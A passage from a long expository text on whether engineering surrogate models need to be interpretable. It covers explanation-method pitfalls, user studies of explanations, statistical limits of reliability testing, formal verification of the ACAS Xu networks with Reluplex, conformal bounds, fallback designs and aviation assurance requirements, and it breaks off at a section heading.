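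LIME's explanations can change from run to run because it fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of a point. For example, dynamic pressure near sea level is $0.6V^2$, so its slope at 75 m/s is 90. A line through random points at 70 and 90 m/s has a slope of 96, and one through 60 and 80 m/s has a slope of 84. LIME uses many more points, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a thesis on explaining models that monitor industrial equipment, shows LIME producing different explanations for the same operating point of a gas turbine plant.

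Engineers can detect this kind of instability by repeating the calculation, but repetition won't reveal every unfaithful explanation. The value of −4.5 for altitude contains no sampling error, so it would be the same every time. People can also design a model so that its explanations look innocent.

### A formula can fit without being a law

A formula found by symbolic regression can't misrepresent the model, because the formula is the model. But a reader may mistake a good fit for a physical law.

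Consider a black surface that radiates heat to surroundings at 300 kelvin. Its net heat loss per square metre is

$$q = \sigma\left(T^4 - 300^4\right), \qquad \sigma = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}.$$

If engineers run a simulator only for surfaces between 600 and 800 kelvin, a search for short formulas could return

$$\hat{q} = 1.97 \times 10^{-8}\; T^{4.155}.$$

This formula is accurate to within 1% in that range, and its R² is above 0.999. It also looks plausible, because the exponent is close to the 4 in the law of thermal radiation. Yet it predicts that a surface at 300 kelvin loses about 390 watts per square metre to surroundings at the same temperature, when the true figure is zero.

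Including the temperature of the surroundings would have barely improved the fit to the simulator runs, because it never changed and had little effect on such hot surfaces. The fractional exponent suggests that something is missing, but engineers need a wider range of runs or knowledge of how radiation works to find out what.

### Do readable models help people catch errors?

Even a completely faithful explanation may not improve decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the same prediction, but only some saw the model's coefficients. The model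 used either two of the facts or all eight.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They reported 0.25 points more confidence in it, on a five-point scale, than people with the opaque eight-input model, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

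The researchers also included unusual apartments that the model overpriced. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so its prediction for an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

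In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers measured how far each person then moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the person's first and final estimates and $m$ is the model's prediction. The weight was not significantly different between the two-input formula and the opaque eight-input model. This time, seeing the coefficients didn't make people worse at correcting errors.

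The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, suggests why. People who saw the coefficients were again at a disadvantage when they received no warning, but the disadvantage essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overload people with information and distract them from the apartment itself. They suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until someone requests them.

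### Data scientists and scrambled explanations

Professional data scientists can also misread explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model with readable curves, and five used SHAP on boosted decision trees. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find, most of them planted in the data. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

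On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed a problem with the spike. One who didn't question it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only three recognized that two inputs both described education, so each seemed less important than education really was. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

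The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them scrambled charts in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to the content. But they weren't significantly more likely to mention suspicions or to rate the model unready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought it was ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe the score shown in the explanation of a single prediction, and fewer than 2% could do so for the other charts.

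People who used the interpretable additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, and scrambled charts reduced their confidence in the model more. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were more cautious about using the model. However, Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis of experience in advance, and experience correlated only weakly with confidence (−0.17 and −0.27).

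Kaur (2024) reports several other studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused explanation tools and trusted them too much.

### The DARPA programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a large research programme on explainable AI. Its user studies involved about 12,700 people, according to Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the studies, and the rest worked alone, for example online.

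The participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting the explanations could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

That last finding seems to contradict the apartment experiments. Both could be right if the DARPA explanations drew attention to what was strange about a case, as the warning message did, while a list of coefficients drew attention away from it. The slides don't show how large the benefit was or which explanations produced it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their situation.

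Some of the programme's results also measured something other than better decisions. In one study, radiologists saw examples that explained how an algorithm identified a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at predicting the condition, which shows that they understood the algorithm but not that they made better diagnoses. In another project, researchers used explanation techniques to improve an image classifier without anyone needing to read the explanations, and its accuracy at recognizing aircraft types rose from 87.5% to 88.9%.

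### Too much reliance and too little

An explanation that reduces over-reliance on a model may also lead people to ignore it when it is right. Specialists make both mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. It also cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found too little reliance was more common, although this varied considerably with context.

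People can make worse decisions when they rely too little on a model. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) tested experts who had limited time to make decisions about texts with a model's help. The experts scored at least 9.5 points lower than the model alone on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model didn't reliably stop people from relying too much or too little on it, and in some cases may have contributed to these mistakes.

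Explanations may help people more when they take little effort to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance if they were easy to understand. People also used explanations more often when good performance earned a larger reward. These conditions fit an engineer's situation fairly well, since specialists can often check a trend at a glance and missing an error can have serious consequences.

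### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers are closer to the people who would use a surrogate during operations. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes a study that recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. The controllers supervised a system that advised heading changes to keep aircraft apart. They saw only the new heading at the lowest level of transparency. The next level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also gave a written explanation, including how far apart the system aimed to keep the aircraft.

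The researchers expected controllers to respond more favourably when the system was more transparent. They found no significant overall effect, and the results leaned slightly the other way. The controllers' own preferences seemed to matter more. In one scenario, with the fullest explanation, controllers who normally left about as much space as the system proposed changed the separation by a median of zero. Those with different habits changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

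Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they end up disagreeing with the advice. That aim is sensible, but the study measured responses such as acceptance, workload and reaction time, so it doesn't show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar study of 21 expert and student controllers. The simplest display showed a proposed solution and the instructions for carrying it out. A second added a heat map of safe and dangerous paths, and a third used a storyboard to show the steps, an alternative solution and the consequences of waiting. In the debriefings, all the experts preferred the simplest display, mainly because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred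 it. Some controllers warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

The experts had limited training with the new displays, and the simplest one resembled tools they already knew, so familiarity may explain part of their preference. Many controllers still saw a use for the fuller explanations in training or planning, when they would have more time.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging but preliminary evidence, and doesn't give the number of controllers studied. Controllers said what they were thinking as they watched two automated agents direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that influenced each decision. This helped the controllers diagnose a fault in Hawk, the simpler agent, which treated one aircraft as a threat to another although the gap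 was closing at only 12 knots. Falcon, which plans for many aircraft at once, showed its complete plans, but the controllers found them harder to interpret. The controllers' trust depended on whether an agent met their professional standards, so understanding its decisions sometimes made them trust it less.

These studies don't cover pilots, reactor operators or design engineers, whose tasks are different. Even for air traffic control, Westin and colleagues say there is too little evidence for stable conclusions about the benefits of transparency or how best to display it.

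### An engineer has weeks, an operator has seconds

The apartment experiments also offer an argument for readable models. The formula distracted participants, but it helped the researchers find the model's weakness. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments accordingly. They note that choosing them would have been harder with an opaque model.

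An engineer who reviews a surrogate is in a similar position to those researchers and has time to compare several explanations, repeat unstable ones and run the simulator wherever a curve looks suspicious. An operator has to act while the situation changes and may gain more from a warning that current conditions are unlike those used to build the surrogate than from an explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes this distinction. Controllers and instructors can replay the agent's decisions step by step for validation and training, but the designers think showing this much detail during routine work would be an unnecessary burden.

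Time alone isn't enough to catch wrong explanations, though. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey typically spent about 44 minutes on it and still accepted scrambled explanations. One participant in the earlier study found the tool's output hard to judge without a hypothesis. An engineer who writes down the expected trends before looking at the charts can check the charts against them.

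### How much do these experiments say about specialists?

Defenders of explanation can reply that we learn little about aerodynamicists or reactor physicists from members of the public paid a few dollars to estimate apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that results might differ with specialists, other models or other subjects. Most of the data scientists knew about machine learning but were unfamiliar with the income data. An engineer who knows the physics can notice a wrong curve that a layperson would accept.

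This reply is somewhat persuasive, and the controllers who diagnosed Hawk's excessive caution are evidence for it. But expertise doesn't guarantee that explanations will help, as the physicians who abandoned correct diagnoses show. Specialists can also invent a physical reason for a false pattern, much as the data scientists found reasons to accept the spike at age 38. None of these experiments tested engineers who had weeks to review a surrogate, which is the case where explanation seems most likely to help.

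An engineering team could run such a test itself by planting known faults in several copies of a surrogate, such as a missing input or a trend with the wrong sign, and asking reviewers to find them. Half the reviewers would receive explanations, and the others would spend the same time running extra tests. The team could then count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised.

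## Can a model be trusted without being read?

Explanations can be wrong, and people often misread the correct ones. Some philosophers therefore argue that users should look for direct evidence of a model's reliability. They say people can rely on a model that nobody can interpret if they have enough of this evidence.

### The case against requiring interpretability

Medicine is the usual example of trusting something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone could explain its effect, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they thought removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. If tested results are more dependable than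 theories, a hospital that picks a readable model over a more accurate opaque one harms the patients whose illnesses the readable model misses. It should instead test each model on one specific task and use it only for that task.

This argument is strongest where people know little about causes. Structural engineers can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load and use the calculation to explain their design. Aerospace and nuclear engineers are mostly in a similar position, so they can check a readable surrogate against physics more thoroughly than doctors can check one against biology. Critical heat flux, which researchers still don't fully understand, is closer to the medical cases.

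Even in medicine, the argument against black-box models may not cover every use. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions the demand for interpretability. She argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can determine whether a particular technical feature provides it. She adds that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. In his summary of her paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked the reason for an answer, describes how their neurons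 are firing, and her admission that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Her first objection is less serious for surrogates, because engineers can state how many terms a formula has and which physical checks it allows, even if they disagree about when a formula stops being readable. Her second objection is harder to answer. If the aim is to find dangerous errors, engineers should compare reading the model with every other way of finding them.

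### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain why people can trust computer simulations, using a theory they call computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, yet engineers rely on the results. Durán and Formanek trace this trust to four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Their theory challenges the demand for a readable surrogate, because the original simulator may be just as hard to follow as an unreadable surrogate. However, engineers can usually inspect a simulator's physical laws one at a time, which they can't do with a neural network's weights.

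Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true. He groups the evidence for reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as low error rates and tolerance of new conditions. The second is how well the algorithm incorporates scientific theories, laws and expertise. The third is scrutiny by a wider community, for example through debate and replication.

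Durán therefore thinks high accuracy is not enough. He discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning it would rank a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not merely memorized the photos. Durán still sees no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. He also doesn't think it would help to know which parts of the network produced the score. He allows that a defender of post-hoc explanation could reply that an explanation might show that the network used nothing relevant to crime.

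*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which would mean basing reliability on how often an algorithm has been right. Durán prefers to define reliability by how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not occurred. This suits engineers better, because a surrogate may have to work in conditions in which it has not yet been used. He warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses.

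The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't tell an engineer how to weigh the evidence. Durán admits that he has no complete answer for cases where the indicators conflict. His second type of evidence also favors readable models, because it is easier to confirm that a model respects a physical law when the law is visible in it. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two sides. He considers opacity a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to ensure that a model generalizes and to help clinicians make good decisions with it. An engineer who accepts this still has to find another way to show that an opaque surrogate will work in new conditions.

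### How many tests would be enough?

The obvious way is to test it. Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers need so many failure-free trials that a system with a failure rate of $p$ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

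$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours probably the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners. Officially the figure excludes software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure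 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

If each hour counts as a trial, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that the chance of failure is below one in a billion per hour. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a limit ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. The first failure would then take an average of ten billion hours of operation, which is about 1.14 million years with a single copy or 114 years with 10,000.

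Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for at least another $t$ hours is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

This equals one half when $t = t_0$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should see only an even chance of another 1,000, and would need to observe a billion failure-free hours before seeing an even chance of a billion more.

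If a test reveals a fault, engineers can't correct it and still count the test hours already completed, because the correction may introduce a new fault. This is a particular problem for neural networks, since retraining can change every weight. Some faults are also extremely rare. In data from several large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

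### Testing a fast surrogate against a slow simulator

A surrogate can make billions of predictions quickly, but testing each one requires a correct answer, which usually means a simulator run. Shukla and colleagues' hypersonic simulator would take about seven years on 400 processor cores to complete the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Jeong and colleagues had 1,100 test accidents for their reactor surrogate. Even if it had passed every one, they could have been 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%.

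In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and wrote that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts remained, such as whether the testing software and its source of correct answers were right. For a surrogate, the source of correct answers is the simulator, which may itself be wrong.

The amount of testing a system needs depends on how often it receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a controller receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of tests to meet their target, while one receiving a single input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A surrogate that advises on rare events could therefore be much easier to test than one inside a flight control system, if engineers can quickly get the correct answers to compare with its outputs.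 In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures in avionics, but that this limit is not low enough.

### Evidence about the design

Feasible tests provide so little information about very rare failures that most of an engineer's confidence has to come from evidence about the system's design and construction. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only 1,000. The test barely affects the conclusion, so that person must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test starts.

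A lack of such evidence can be fatal. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses of radiation because of software faults. Its makers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

A good record with earlier products helps less than one might expect. If all we know about a development method is that it has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance that the method will fail on the next product is still about 8%.

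Engineers could also build two versions and hope they never fail together. If the failures were independent, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 trials would fail together once in ten billion. Experiments have found a much smaller benefit, partly because an input difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the other. Two neural networks fitted to the same simulator runs would probably have this problem too, since both would have to interpolate across the same gaps between runs.

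Littlewood and Strigini also recommend simple designs, because complexity leads to errors. Their advice favours a short formula over a neural network. But an opaque network can also have strong design evidence if engineers can prove mathematically how it behaves.

### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

The best-known such proof concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers built a table using dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each situation, it scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

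The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing points where the scores changed smoothly, but it still listed 120 million situations and needed more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that older avionics computers would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

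The researchers first tried simpler models. Linear regression had an error about as large as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was nearly useless. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations, and a tree of that size would be impossible to read. A neural network needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

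A network trained in the ordinary way matched only 72–74% of the table's turning advice. When two options had similar scores, even a small error could reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for errors that made the best option look worse or the others look better, which raised the match to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and performance, and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removed artefacts caused by the gaps between the table's entries.

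### What Reluplex checked

A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until vertical separation is lost. Each had 300 hidden units, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the formula above, that many encounters without a failure would rule out only failure rates above two in a million. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that properties held for every input in a given range.

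Their method works on networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has just two modes, and in either mode its output is a linear function of its input. Consider an invented network with two such units:

$$y = \max(0,\, x) + \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

To prove that $y$ is never less than 1, one looks for an input that would make it less than 1:

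| First unit | Second unit | Inputs covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $x$ from 0 to 1 | exactly 1 |
| On | Off | $x$ of 1 or more | $x$, so at least 1 |
| Off | On | $x$ of 0 or less | $1-x$, so at least 1 |
| Off | Off | none, since $x$ can't be both below 0 and above 1 | none |

These four cases cover infinitely many inputs, so the proof is complete, whereas no number of individual tests would be.

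With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ on-off combinations, or about $10^{90}$, far too many to check individually. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by adapting the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, including the ReLU rule that links a unit's input to its output, and repairs the violations one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The search ends when Reluplex finds an input that violates the property or establishes that none exists.

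Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 |
| The networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
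| The same, for a slower aircraft straight ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved for all |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| Four rules for other specific situations | 1 each | All proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total, and one of the four in the last row took 50 hours. The researchers caution that their program used rounded decimal arithmetic. They limited the build-up of rounding errors but could not guarantee that these errors never affected a result.

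### How far verification reaches

In the worst case, the time needed to verify a network grows extremely quickly with its size. Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. They could prove that small changes to a particular input would not alter the advice, but they could prove this for all inputs at once only for small networks. Later tools are faster and can check larger networks, especially when the property concerns a small region around one input. Researchers are still extending the method to other designs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks, which mostly process images.

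Proving a few properties of a network also doesn't guarantee that it matches the table. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) notes that compression with neural networks alone loses information, and describes a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

A simple way to trust the network without reading it would be to compare it with all 120 million entries in the table, which a computer can do quickly, and store a correction wherever the two disagree. If 5% of the entries needed correcting, and each correction took 14 bytes, the corrections would fill 84 megabytes and still fit on older hardware. The aircraft would have to round each situation to the nearest entry before consulting the network, losing the benefit of the network's smoothness, but its advice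 would match the table exactly.

Few surrogates in aerospace and nuclear engineering have a reference model this easy to consult. A flow simulator accepts infinitely many inputs, each run is slow, and its code is usually far too complicated to include in a proof. Engineers can still try to prove that a surrogate never predicts a negative pressure, or that its predicted drag always rises with speed, but they generally can't prove that it agrees with the simulator everywhere.

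### Statistical bounds on the error

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can estimate how large the surrogate's errors are likely to be. Conformal prediction does this for any model, however opaque, and researchers have also applied it to polynomial chaos expansions. Engineers set aside $n$ simulator runs that they did not use for fitting, calculate the size of the surrogate's error on each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If they will accept a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, they take the error at position

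$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. They then add and subtract this error, $q$, to give each new prediction a range of $\hat{f}(x) \pm q$.

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true simulator result lies within the range. The calculation requires no assumptions about the surrogate or the shape of the error distribution.

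The 95% is an average over many possible sets of 99 runs, and for any one set the true figure could easily be 92% or 98%. It is also an average over operating conditions. A surrogate could be right in 99% of cruising conditions and only 60% of those near a stall, and still average 95% if near-stall conditions were rare in the data. The guarantee can also fail when an engineer uses the surrogate to search for the best design. The search favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, so the surrogate's errors on those designs are not typical.

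The limit on testing also applies to conformal prediction. Since $k$ can't be larger than $n$, a 99.9% range requires at least 999 runs, and an error probability of one in a billion requires about a billion.

### Errors on the safe side

Sometimes only one direction of error is dangerous. If a surrogate predicts how much runway an aircraft needs to stop, an overestimate may be inconvenient, but an underestimate could cause an accident. Airbus has researched surrogates that err only on the safe side, and a simple version adds a margin to every prediction:

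$$\hat{f}_{\text{safe}}(x) = \hat{f}(x) + s.$$

Engineers can set $s$ to the surrogate's largest underestimate in a fresh set of simulator runs. If that is 40 metres in 3,000 runs, a prediction of 1,500 metres becomes 1,540. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests, they can be 95% confident that the adjusted surrogate underestimates the simulator in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. With 59 runs, they could be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than one in 20, the "95/95" standard used in nuclear safety.

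The margin may rule out runways that are long enough. The method also requires knowing which direction of error is safe. For critical heat flux, predicting too low is safer, since the real limit is then higher than the reactor's operators think. A collision-avoidance system has no such direction, because turning left is sometimes safe and sometimes disastrous.

### Simple fallback functions

Engineers can also limit the damage from a bad prediction by adding a simpler function that takes over when the surrogate looks wrong. Suppose a simulator gives an aircraft's stopping distance in metres as $v^2/4$, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second, and engineers store its results for every even speed. The distance is 1,521 metres at 78 m/s and 1,600 metres at 80 m/s. Stopping distance always increases with speed, so the distance at 79 m/s must lie between those two values. The engineers accept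 the surrogate's prediction if it lies in that range and otherwise use 1,600 metres. Their answer can't be wrong by more than 79 metres, even if the surrogate is a network that nobody understands. An engineer who can't accept any underestimate can use 1,600 metres whatever the surrogate predicts.

The rule is short enough to check by hand, and it relies on a physical fact about braking that engineers know without looking inside the network. It requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs. For example, storing a result for every combination of six inputs, with ten values each, would take a million simulator runs.

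A simple second system can also make very low failure rates easier to justify. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right system layout reduces the calculation to plain arithmetic. Imagine two systems that can each shut down a plant. One is complicated and fails at most once in 10,000 emergencies. The other is so simple that engineers are 99.9% sure it has no faults at all. A dangerous failure requires the first system to fail and the second to be imperfect, so its probability is at most

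$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}.$$

Demonstrating that figure by testing alone would take about 30 million failure-free trials, but the complicated system needs only 30,000. The rest of the argument depends on the simple system, where readability and formal proof are most useful. Engineers must also justify the 99.9% figure, and their doubts about the two systems must be independent. If both systems rely on the same mistaken requirement, multiplying the probabilities gives false confidence.

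### Which properties should engineers prove?

A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. The ACAS Xu proof about an approaching aircraft, for example, applies when the two aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and their combined speed is at least 1,940 feet per second, so they would close the gap in less than a second. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice, but it doesn't show whether the networks warn early enough to prevent a collision.

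People can also specify the wrong property. Thirty-five networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option for a distant aircraft, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may still advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) discusses three properties that help separate these problems. Correctness means that a system does what its specification requires, and a proof can provide evidence of this. Intent means that the specification captures what people want. Innocuity means that parts of the system not required by the specification have no unacceptable effects. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

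Reading a model can suggest properties to test for that engineers would otherwise miss. The Michigan formula for the temperature at the centre of nuclear fuel had a sudden jump that its high R² did not reveal. Anyone who noticed the jump could make it a general rule that a small change in heating must cause only a small change in temperature. A verification tool could then check other surrogates for the same fault, including neural networks that are too large to read.

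Engineers can also find properties that a surrogate should obey in conservation laws, past accidents and the known limits of a material. The ACAS Xu researchers illustrated the behaviour they expected with maps of the advice for each position of the other aircraft, a simple kind of post-hoc explanation. They had already seen in simulations the fault that Reluplex confirmed, in which a network neither repeated "weak left" nor advised "clear of conflict".

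Reading the model therefore helps most when the reference is slow to consult. With a table like that of ACAS Xu, a computer can compare every entry and find disagreements that nobody anticipated, so reading the model would add little. When a simulator takes 20 hours per run, engineers can check only a few places, and they can use a suspicious term in a formula to decide where to look.

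## What do aviation and defence authorities require?

When a surrogate supports the approval of an aircraft, engineers have to convince an aviation authority to trust it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed objectives for learned models, including two specifically for surrogates. Most of the evidence it asks for concerns data, testing and monitoring, and explanation supplements this evidence.

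### Why ordinary software assurance doesn't fit

Authorities normally judge aviation software by how engineers developed it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, engineers write down what the program must do, divide each requirement into more detailed ones, and write code to meet those. They then show that each part of the code serves a requirement and that their tests have run it. If a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 150 metres with its wheels up, a reviewer can find the lines that check the height and the wheels. The reviewer can also question any line that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended.

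This method reveals very little about a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a few predictions will execute every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which a training algorithm set to reduce an error, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that engineers may be unable to fully describe a learned model's behaviour by breaking requirements down. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that sets common standards for European space projects, likewise explains that ECSS's existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems.

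The difficulty is smaller for a readable surrogate. An engineer can use physics to justify every part of the formula for dynamic pressure, $\frac{1}{2}\rho V^2$. But many fitted formulas contain numbers that come only from the data, such as the 0.39 and 0.40 in the Michigan formula for critical heat flux. A reviewer can read those numbers but can't explain why they are right, so a readable model also needs evidence about its data.

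### Learning assurance

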